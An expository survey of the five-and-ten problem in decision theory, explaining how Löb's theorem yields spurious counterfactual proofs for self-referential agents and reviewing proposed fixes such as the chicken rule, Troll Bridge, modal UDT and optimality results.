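# Proposed solutions to the five-and-ten problem: the chicken rule, modal UDT, exploration and logical induction

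## How a valid proof leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory and mathematical logic about agents that can reason about their own source code. The agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. But an agent written in some natural ways proves, with no error in the logic, that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The conditional it relies on ("if I take the $10, I get $0") is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Such a conditional is usually called a spurious counterfactual, and its proof a spurious proof. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and on the forum LessWrong did most of the work on the problem. The main proposed fixes are the chicken rule, modal UDT, random exploration, and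 conditioning on the beliefs of a logical inductor.

In a textbook decision problem, the world is a function from actions to payoffs, and the agent picks the action with the highest payoff. An agent that is itself part of the world has no such function. Its action is a fact about the world that it may be able to deduce, and it only ever takes one action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties such agents face, uses the five-and-ten problem as its main illustration. The agent compares taking $5 with taking $10, but with enough self-knowledge it could show that one of these scenarios is inconsistent, so it is unclear what the agent is comparing.

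An agent choosing between two bills on a table doesn't need to reason about itself. It can find the place where the world depends on its choice, substitute 5 and then 10, and compare the results. This method fails when the world contains other copies of the agent, or predictors that run its code, and nobody has marked where they are. Vladimir Slepnev and others built proof-searching agents for those cases. These agents are a formal version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the policy with the best consequences given that the agent's algorithm outputs that policy.

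Slepnev (2010) gave the original design in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns this action, the world returns that utility", and then takes the action with the highest utility it found. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent will not also take a second box, which holds $1,000. In Slepnev's program, the prediction and the choice are both calls to the same agent. The agent can easily prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. It does not need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of it, because it can work out the consequences of each action by proof. This advantage is why people tried to repair the design when they found a flaw in it.

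### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem needs only two short programs, an agent A and a universe U:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      for x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
    else:                            return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
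    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's by quining, a standard trick for writing a program that contains its own text. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks. The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false, so a conditional with a false first part is always true.

If the agent's proof search runs long enough, the agent always returns 5. This is surprising because taking the $5 is not better than taking the $10. From the code, one would expect the search to find no proof that it is, and the agent to return its default, 10.

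### Provability and Löb's theorem

The agent's proofs are written in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists its axioms, which cover the successor function, addition and multiplication, and include induction for every formula of the language. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas that a machine can check. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can prove statements about what a given program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. "□X" means "X is provable in PA".

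A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

Any actual search for proofs has to stop somewhere. Slepnev disliked this because the cut-off is an arbitrary constant unrelated to the decision problem. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011), he therefore gave the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that reports whether any given statement is provable. The argument below is easiest to follow if we first assume the agent has such an oracle and consider limits on proof search afterwards.

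Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is this: if PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X. In symbols,

□(□X → X) → □X.

Someone who trusts PA will accept "if X is provable, then X" for every X, but PA proves this statement only when it already proves X. When X is a contradiction, the statement amounts to "PA is consistent", and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that the hypothesis concerns what PA can prove about itself, not our own confidence in PA. So to apply the theorem to the agent, we have to check that PA can carry out the relevant reasoning.

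### The spurious proof

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not returned 10. The second half of P has a false antecedent, so it is true as well. Hence P is true.
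4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing except the source code of the two programs, and PA can follow that. So PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is valid even though step 1 assumes what step 5 concludes. Step 1 is only a supposition inside a conditional, and Löb's theorem justifies dropping it. Demski and Garrabrant write that the argument "sounds circular, but sadly, is logically correct".

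PA is still consistent and sound. It also proves the conditional we wanted, that if A returns 10 then U returns 10, which follows directly from the universe's code. Together with the spurious conditional about the $10, this implies that A does not return 10, which is true. Both conditionals are correct, but the agent acts on the spurious one. More thinking time doesn't help, since it only makes the search more certain to reach the spurious proof.

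If the agent's search is limited, step 1 needs the proof of P to be short enough to find, which the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee. Andrew Critch (2019) proved a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. He assumed that proof length grows linearly when the system has to verify proofs internally, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the result assuming only polynomial growth. Patrick LaVictoire, discussing his lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire 2015), also reported that phenomena of this type are the same in the bounded setting once the bounds are large enough. A limit protects the agent only if it is too low to reach the spurious proof, and a limit that low may also rule out the legitimate proofs.

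A proof-searching agent that uses a sound system can reject an action because it underestimates the payoff, but it cannot choose an action because it overestimates the payoff. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* includes an informal variant with such an overestimate. The agent reasons that it will never choose the $5, that a false statement implies anything, that choosing the $5 therefore implies an arbitrarily high payoff, and that it had better choose the $5. If a proof-searching agent acted on a proof of this in PA, it would take the $5 and receive $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. Slepnev made essentially this point in 2010, arguing that the theorem the agent acts on must be correct because the agent makes its premise true by acting. The agent in the five-and-ten problem expects $5 and gets $5. Its action doesn't test its estimate for the $10,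 and it rejects the $10 because that estimate is unfairly low.

The problem arises for agents that compare actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) contrasts Slepnev's agent with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that acts once it has proved that some action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. That design avoids the problem because it needs no theorem about the actions it does not take. Realistic agents can still face the problem without being perfect maximisers. Fallenstein observed that it is enough for an agent to have a fallback action and a rule to depart from it on a proof that something else is better. Program A above is such an agent, with the $10 as its fallback.

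### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged. The agent takes the $5 because its code outputs 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions lead to, and take whichever action the proof shows to be better. Its choice would then depend on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since proving that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10 is very easy.

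This depends on the universe being simple. If we replace U with a program that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the honest proof gets longer because it has to work through the complicated code. The spurious proof doesn't involve working out what the universe does when the agent takes the $10, so it stays about the same length. Once the program is complicated enough, the spurious proof is the shorter of the two.

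Slepnev (2012) had already worked through a similar case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, crediting Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The universe returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Slepnev showed, again using Löb's theorem, how to write a proof supplier that gives the agent a valid proof that action 1 is best. Checking that proofs are valid therefore doesn't protect the agent from choosing a bad action. He found it more troubling that a bad supplier could arise by accident. If a long computation precedes the "return 10" branch and the supplier starts with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first.

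### Probabilities do not remove the problem

An agent that weighs probabilities instead of searching for proofs has its own version of the trouble. To estimate how good an outcome B would be after an action A, the standard method is to condition on A. If the agent already knows that it will not take A, then P(A) = 0, so P(B & A) = 0 too, and

P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A) = 0/0.

An idealised Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If the agent is deterministic and knows its code, its own action is a logical truth, so it gives probability 0 to taking the other bill, and the expected payoff of taking that bill is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask what conditioning on such an event could mean. If an algorithm outputs something other than what it outputs, which laws of logic have failed,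 and what else fails with them? They leave open whether the question has a good answer. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, regards the spurious proofs and the probabilistic failures as one problem in two settings. That seems right to me, because in both settings nothing constrains the agent's estimate of the payoff from the action it doesn't take.

(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should end "which seems right: in both, nothing disciplines the estimate for the action not taken.")

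Rewarding an agent for accurate beliefs does not stop it from taking the worse action. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a module that assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, so a test that penalises belief in false statements would not penalise the module.

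Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that the difficulty goes away once the agent is a little unsure of itself. People often suggest this solution because no real machine can be certain of its hardware, so no action has a probability of exactly zero. The first reason is that an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often run the usual argument within that 95%. The second is that a conditional probability can be well defined without being sensible. In an example they take from Rob Bensinger, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. The agent is therefore accurate in estimating that things go badly if it goes right, but the estimate has nothing to do with where the right-hand path leads. If this is why the agent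 always goes left, something is wrong, and doubt about its hardware has only replaced an undefined 0/0 with a number that is a bad guide to which path to take.

### What a fix would have to deliver

The agent must take the $10, but this is a weak test because an agent can pass it for bad reasons. Slepnev noted that if the slow branch of his universe returned 0 instead of 10, the agent would take the correct action because of the same spurious proof.

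So the agent's beliefs about the action it does not take should be reasonable too. People are not perfect at this. Asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might answer that they would have to be blind. Such an absurd belief is harmless unless it is about the better bill, in which case it can lead the agent to take the worse one. But nobody has a ready definition of "reasonable". Slepnev distinguished "silly" counterfactuals from "serious" ones and said that he could not state the exact difference.

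Finally, neither the choice nor the beliefs should depend on an accidental detail of the code, such as which action is the default or which proof comes first. In the discussion under that post, a reader proposed calling a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by showing that its first half is false. Someone replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this criterion. A good fix should still work after such changes, and should give the same answer when someone replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to read.

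## The chicken rule: taking any action the agent proves it will not take

Vladimir Nesov proposed the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Without this rule, the agent in the five-and-ten problem finds a proof that it will not take the $10 and leaves the $10 on the table, which makes the proof's conclusion true. An agent following the rule would take the $10, making the conclusion false.

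Nesov dated his explicit version of the rule to April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle. Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much nicer result there, which Slepnev wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

### Slepnev's agent

The agent reasons in a formal system S, such as PA, and a provability oracle tells it what S proves.

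```
A():
    1. for each action a:
           if S proves "A() ≠ a":  return a
    2. for each action a:
           find a utility u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
           (if some action has no such u, give up)
    3. return the action with the highest u found in step 2
```

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, but the same argument applies to the two bills. S proves "10 leads to 10" and "5 leads to 5" from the universe's code without examining the agent. Suppose S also proved the spurious "10 leads to 0". The universe cannot return both 10 and 0, so S would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would find that proof in step 1 and take the $10, so S would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. (If S had also proved that the agent does not take the $5, and the agent checked that first, it would take the $5, and S would still have proved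 something false.) A sound S therefore proves only the true payoffs, so the agent finds 5 and 10 in step 2 and takes the $10.

The Löbian argument for the spurious proof fails at its first step, where a proof of the spurious sentence led the agent to take the $5. If the agent follows the chicken rule and checks the $10 first, such a proof makes it take the $10 and get $10, so the sentence is false. PA can therefore no longer derive "if the sentence is provable, then it is true", which Löb's theorem requires.

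Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. A theory can prove a false statement about the agent's action without proving a contradiction.

The agent cannot complete this argument itself. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if S proved that it fails to prove some statement, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a sound S. We can therefore know that the agent takes the $10, but the agent cannot. The purpose of the rule is to keep the agent from knowing this. The universe is still deterministic, but as Slepnev put it, the determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

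S therefore stays consistent if we add the assumption that the agent takes the $5, or instead the assumption that it takes the $10, so each action gets a coherent theory of what would follow from it. A commenter on Slepnev's post at first hoped that this was a general recipe for building counterfactual worlds, and then found it less interesting. We could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse, but we would have to find every copy of the agent in the universe, and someone who can do that has already solved the problem. The chicken rule avoids this search because the agent makes itself unpredictable from the inside, wherever its copies are.

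A weakness of step 2 is that S must prove a payoff for every action. A reader suggested treating an action with no provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call such an agent optimal. He added that universes with such actions often come up in games between players who are not identical.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, accepts that the rule blocks spurious proofs but finds it "not a wholly satisfactory solution". His first complaint is that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge deliberately. This is a drawback even though the agent never triggers the rule if its proof system is sound, because an agent that plans ahead has good reasons to predict its own actions.

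He also doubts that the rule is stable. He leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own source code would delete the rule. The agent can't settle this by proving that the rule never triggers, since that would again be a proof that S is consistent.

The obvious way to adapt the rule to an agent that uses probabilities is to have it take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen points out that in a framework by Paul Christiano and others, which lets an agent have coherent beliefs about its own beliefs, the adapted rule may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal. Still, he proves that for one class of agents that know the order of their own proof search, only playing chicken, or something equivalent, guarantees the best action.

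In March 2013 the LessWrong user Karl found a more concrete fault. Step 1 does not specify which action to check first, and the order matters. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets 0, the lowest. Two copies of Slepnev's agent cooperate with each other. Now suppose the players are identical except that one first checks for a proof that it will not defect and the other first checks for a proof that it will not cooperate.

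PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it has models (structures in which all its axioms hold) where PA counts as inconsistent. In such a model every statement counts as provable, so step 1 fires on whichever action comes first. The defect-first player therefore defects and gets 5, while the cooperate-first player cooperates and gets 0. Anything PA proves must hold in all its models, including this one. So 0 is the only payoff PA could prove for the cooperate-first player's cooperation, and that player will not cooperate. Similarly, PA could prove only a payoff of 5 for the defect-first player's defection. If it did, that player would defect and receive 5, which requires the opponent to cooperate. Since the opponent will not cooperate, there is no such proof, and the defect-first player gives up at step 2 without choosing an action.

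A reader asked whether it would help to go through all the theorems of PA and take the first action that a theorem rules out. Karl replied that the problem returns if the two players list the theorems in different orders, unless PA can prove that they would choose matching actions. He thought no version of the rule avoids this, because the agent's behaviour always depends on what happens in the models where PA is inconsistent. It is uncomfortable for the outcome to depend on the order of two checks, which is an accidental detail of the code.

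### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem that exploits the same dependence. Sam Eisenstat found the results, and Demski (2019) gave them their usual form in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth +10, being on the bridge when it explodes −10, and not crossing 0.

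In the probabilistic version, the agent has a probability distribution P that assigns probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one.

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0:        cross
    if P(not cross) = 0:    do not cross
    otherwise:              take the action with the higher expected
                            utility; in a tie, do not cross

U():
    if A() does not cross:                      return 0
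    if A() crosses because P(cross) = 0:        return −10
    if A() crosses for any other reason:        return +10
```

The agent's first two lines state the chicken rule in terms of probabilities, so the agent never has to condition on an action of probability zero. The troll counts the agent's reason as dumb if the agent acted because of the first line.

Let B be the sentence "if A crosses, then U = −10". The agent can reason as follows.

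1. Suppose B is provable.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
3. By A's code, either P(cross) = 0 or crossing had the higher expected utility.
4. By line 1, A is certain of B. If P(cross) were above 0, A would therefore put the expected utility of crossing at −10, which is worse than 0. So A must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in line 2: if A crosses, then U = −10. This is B.
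7. Dropping the supposition in line 1: if B is provable, then B.
8. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it does not cross. But if its logic is consistent, the P(cross) = 0 line never runs, and an agent that crossed because it expected to gain from crossing would get the 10.

The size of the loss does not affect the proof, because lines 4 and 5 need only the fact that an explosion is worse than staying put. The same proof works with a loss of 0.000001 instead of 10. An agent weighing the risk would take the size of the loss into account. Let q be its probability that the bridge explodes if it crosses. With a loss of 10, crossing is worthwhile whenever q is below one half, and with a loss of 0.000001, whenever q is below roughly 0.9999999. But the proof fixes q at 1, even if the agent thinks its logic is very unlikely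 to be inconsistent, because all the probability it gives to crossing comes from cases where the chicken rule fired.

Discussing an earlier version of the problem, a reader objected that the result seemed to depend on the agent's default action. In the probabilistic version, the agent could be made to cross when there is a tie. Demski answers that the proof still works if the troll is changed to blow up the bridge on ties as well. He adds that it would be worrying in any case if the agent needed the right default to act sensibly.

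Andrew Jacob Sauer questioned whether the proof applies to an agent that is uncertain about logic. Such an agent may cross because it expects a gain, without having proved that crossing is good. Line 4 then fails if B is provable but the agent hasn't found the proof. If "provable" instead means "within reach of this agent's search", line 4 holds, but then only finitely many statements are provable and the ordinary Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski chose the second reading and appealed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded proofs. He admitted that this needs extra assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right Löbian proof. So the result is secure for a logically omniscient agent, but for a limited one it depends on the details of the search.

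### The dilemma

Demski calls this a catch-22. The agent is vulnerable to a different Löbian proof if it uses the chicken rule, but dropping the rule would allow spurious proofs again, which are a much more common danger than trolls. He is reluctant to reject the rule on this evidence, because something else would then have to block the spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output from its actual one.

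Dropping the rule would not be enough to escape Troll Bridge either. The problem grew from an example in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* that has no chicken rule. The agent in that example takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and action 2 otherwise. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. If the agent takes action 1, then PA has proved that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the agent gets 0. This whole argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

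Eisenstat argues that this reasoning runs causally backwards, because it infers what the proof search must have found from the action, although the search causes the action. In a causal network, one works out the effects of an intervention by cutting the links between an event and its causes and following only its consequences. Eisenstat notes that logic does not yet have a good analogue of this cut.

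### Is it a mistake to refuse?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right. One paraphrased its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up; better not to cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he did not think it obviously sane either. He argued that an agent's reasoning about an action should almost never include the step "I would have to be insane to do this", because an action can then look insane merely because the agent avoids it.

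He illustrated this with chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the move is bad. When pressed, Demski conceded that if a move already looks bad, it is reasonable to expect more bad moves from whoever plays it. The error is to think the move is bad only because of those expected blunders.

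An agent that acts only on proof can never establish that the bridge is safe, because that depends on the consistency of its own logic, so it has some excuse for staying away. Demski criticises only its certainty that the bridge would explode. The probabilistic agent, by contrast, could cross as a calculated risk, and its only grounds for thinking the risk is a bad one are the circular proof. That seems a convincing reason to count its refusal as a mistake.

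Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the source code and sees the agent start across the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use this inference to decide whether to cross. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he was pointing at. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by expected utility given that one takes them, does not distinguish the agent's position from the observer's, because it treats the agent's own action as evidence. Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to that theory. Smoking is harmless in this example, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. An agent who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion gives up smoking without lowering its risk of cancer.

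Troll Bridge may also be too hard, as Demski allows, and any agent that reasons logically may be open to this kind of trick. He does not expect such trolls to be common and uses the problem mainly to test theories of counterfactuals. Still, the problem is fairer than one in which the troll blows up the bridge under everyone, because the agent could cross safely if it reasoned differently about crossing.

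### Keeping counterfactuals apart from conditional beliefs

Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) with a strategy for passing it. He argues that an agent's estimate of what would happen if it acted should equal its expectation conditional on acting, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he thinks Troll Bridge suggests that the agent should not calculate one from the other.

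Suppose an agent's counterfactual estimates are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations are the same. If "crossing leads to −10" were provable, as the Löbian argument supposes, the conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual estimate, which the agent acts on, could stay at +10. The agent might then still cross because crossing looks good, in which case the troll would do nothing and the agent would get 10. Line 4 of the proof therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Since nothing then proves that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation can stay at +10 as well, and the two estimates differ only under the false supposition that crossing provably leads to −10.

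This does not explain why the two estimates should agree. One option is to put very few constraints on counterfactuals and drop the chicken rule. Eisenstat favoured something like this for a time, but Demski's betting argument persuaded him that counterfactuals need tighter constraints. Another option is to use bets that the bookmaker refunds if their condition turns out false, and to keep a proof of "crossing leads to −10" from automatically setting their price. Demski thinks this version would probably still need the chicken rule, but he does not think this dooms it, because the agent could also cross for a good reason, namely that the bets favoured crossing.

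An agent can also pass Troll Bridge by being slightly careless about logic, for instance by not becoming fully certain of what it has proved. Demski finds this unprincipled. Tightening the link between belief and proof improves the agent's beliefs by every other standard, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse. In the discussion of the post, a researcher on infra-Bayesianism suggested studying Troll Bridge in a modal logic built on that theory, but did not know what would result. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part.

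Demski wrote in the 2021 post that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". One reader argued that simply holding fixed the belief that crossing is worth +10 would not solve the problem, because an agent needs some way to correct its counterfactuals when they are wrong. The reader added that once that correction system is specified, it might be possible to build a new troll that tests the system's consistency instead of PA's. Demski replied that the constraints on counterfactuals could be too weak for the Löbian argument to get started.

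## Modal UDT: searching for proofs of the best outcome first

Modal UDT blocks spurious proofs through the order of its proof search, so it doesn't need the chicken rule, a separate step that the agent runs before it looks at any payoffs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome.

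```
A():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":  return a
    return a default action
```

Slepnev (2014), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, wrote this kind of agent in provability logic, the modal logic that reads □ as "PA proves". Actions and outcomes become sentences instead of programs. His simplest agent is a single sentence A, which is true if the agent acts. The agent wants another sentence O to be true:

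A ↔ □(A → O).

So the agent acts exactly when PA proves that O holds if it acts. If O is A itself, PA proves A → A, so the agent acts and O is true. If O is "not A", then A is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false, so the agent does not act and O is again true.

An agent of this kind may mention the universe only inside a □, so it can prove things about the universe but cannot run it. The universe may run the agent, so if the agent could also run the universe, neither would finish. With this restriction, a fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that the agent has exactly one well-defined action in every universe written in the same language.

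### The two bills again

Suppose the agent checks the $5 bill before the $10 bill. It first looks for a proof of "5 leads to 10". If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would act on it and receive only $5. The agent then looks for a proof of "10 leads to 10", which follows from the universe's code, and takes the $10. The spurious sentence "10 leads to 0" could matter only in the last round of the search, which the agent never reaches.

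Proof length matters less for modal UDT than for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, because modal UDT finishes searching for proofs of the $10 outcome before it considers any lower outcome. A short proof of "10 leads to 0" therefore has no advantage over a long proof of "10 leads to 10", provided the agent can find the long one.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the agent needs no explicit chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes a, it gets the best outcome", because the "if" part is provably false, and the search ends in its first round. Since PA is sound, the agent does not take a. It must therefore take another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and soundness guarantees that it gets that outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA rules out none of its actions.

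Some spurious proofs remain, but they are harmless. If the agent checks the $10 bill first, PA can prove that this check succeeds and therefore that the agent takes the $10. "5 leads to 10" then follows because the agent does not take the $5. Slepnev at first wrote that such implications were unprovable, but a commenter corrected him. Another reader concluded that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals need to be eliminated. Someone else could no longer remember why the chicken rule was needed. One answer was that an agent that uses probabilities still needs it to avoid conditioning on an action of probability zero.

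The search also works when the agent plays against a copy of itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the players always act alike. It then searches for a proof that an action leads to 2, finds one in PA for cooperating, and cooperates.

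### Why the best outcome has to come first

Benson-Tilsen studied other search orders. For each action in turn, his agents work down a list of possible payoffs and store the first one that PA proves for that action. They then take the action with the highest stored payoff. Each action can have its own list, and the order of every list can be worked out in PA. He assumes that the universe's code is clear enough for PA to prove every action's true payoff.

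For each action, such an agent can store only the true payoff or the first payoff on its list, so its choice depends only on those two numbers. If PA proves a false payoff as well as the true one, it proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent stores the first one on its list.

Suppose the agent checks 5 first for the $5 bill, and 0 first for the $10 bill.

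1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
2. Then PA proves "10 leads to x" for every x. The agent checks 0 first, so it stores 0 for the $10.
3. For the $5 it checks 5 first, which PA proves from the universe's code, so it stores 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5, and so it does not take the $10.
5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The agent takes the $5.

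If the agent checks 10 first for both bills, it stores 10 for the $10 in step 2, and step 4 no longer follows.

Fixing only one of the lists is not enough in general. Suppose the possible payoffs are 5, 7 and 10, and the agent starts at 5 for action a and at 10 for action b, but a actually yields 10 and b yields 7. A proof that the agent does not take a would make it store 5 for a and at least 7 for b, so it would take b. By Löb's theorem, as before, the agent does take b and gets 7 instead of 10.

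Benson-Tilsen proves that if any action's list starts below the best possible payoff, some assignment of true payoffs makes the agent miss the best action. Only starting every list at that payoff guarantees success. He compares this order to playing chicken, because an action that PA rules out would get the highest possible score and the agent would want to take it. Modal UDT also starts every action at the best outcome, since it tries all the actions on that outcome before moving to a worse one.

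### Fair problems and "evil" ones

The two bills are an easy case because PA can prove what each action pays directly from the code. Fallenstein asked how well modal UDT does in general, which requires a definition of a fair problem. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's action, so any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. It is provably fair if this can be proved in provability logic. A universe that only runs the agent, without checking what PA proves about the agent, is always provably fair.

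No decision theory does best on every fair problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone gave the argument informally, and Fallenstein made it precise. For any decision theory T with at least two actions, there is an "evil" problem that computes which action T would take in that same problem, then pays $5 to an agent that takes that action and $10 to an agent that takes any other. The problem is fair because T's action is a fixed fact, so the payoff depends only on the agent's action. T gets $5, while a trivial program that always takes a different action gets $10.

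Fallenstein's optimality result, from November 2014, therefore treats each problem separately. For every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had earlier proved a version for agents with limited proof search.

1. In a fair problem each action has one true outcome. Let φ be the complete list of which action leads to which outcome. Since φ is true, PA plus φ is still sound.
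2. Let a be an action with the best outcome on the list, and call that outcome o. If the agent took a, it would act like a program that always takes a, and by fairness it would get the same outcome. So PA plus φ proves "if the agent takes a, it gets o", and the search stops there at the latest.
3. If the search stops earlier, it does so at an outcome at least as good as o. The agent then really gets that outcome, because the system is sound. No agent can do better than o, so it gets o or something equally good.

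The drawback is in step 1, where φ contains the answers the agent needs. The agent still has to connect them to its own action, but whoever writes the axiom must already know which action is best.

The follow-up post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens this requirement. Paul Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with one rival theory at a time. If the proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well, because its search stops at the rival's action and outcome if it has not already found something as good or better. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that no special axioms are necessary, because a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the list of answers. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. For large enough n, PA+n proves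 or disproves any given sentence about what a modal agent does in a modal universe. The same result holds for a version of the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

How large n must be depends on the problem, so the "evil" problems remain. The version of modal UDT that uses PA+n has its own evil problem, where it gets $5. A version that uses PA+m, for a large enough m, can prove what the first version does, take the other action and get $10. But that version has an evil problem too, so no single version gets the best outcome on every problem.

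This failure is less serious than it sounds. One commenter argued that the winning agent isn't wiser and only has information that the losing agent lacks. Fallenstein added that the result compares an agent with different agents, but what seems to matter is whether the same agent could have done better by acting differently. In its evil problem it could not, because if it had chosen differently, the problem's calculation of its choice would have changed too, and it would still have received $5.

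### Universes that predict the agent

The optimality result does not extend to universes where the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent's action. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two simple examples. The agent gets a good outcome in the first if and only if PA proves that it takes action a, and in the second if and only if PA proves that it does not. In each universe, some program with a fixed action wins, but no modal decision theory wins in both. If PA were inconsistent, every □ statement would be true and the theory would act the same way in both universes. So PA proves that if the theory acts differently in the two universes, PA is consistent. For the theory to win in both, PA would have to prove that its actions differ, and PA would then prove its own consistency.

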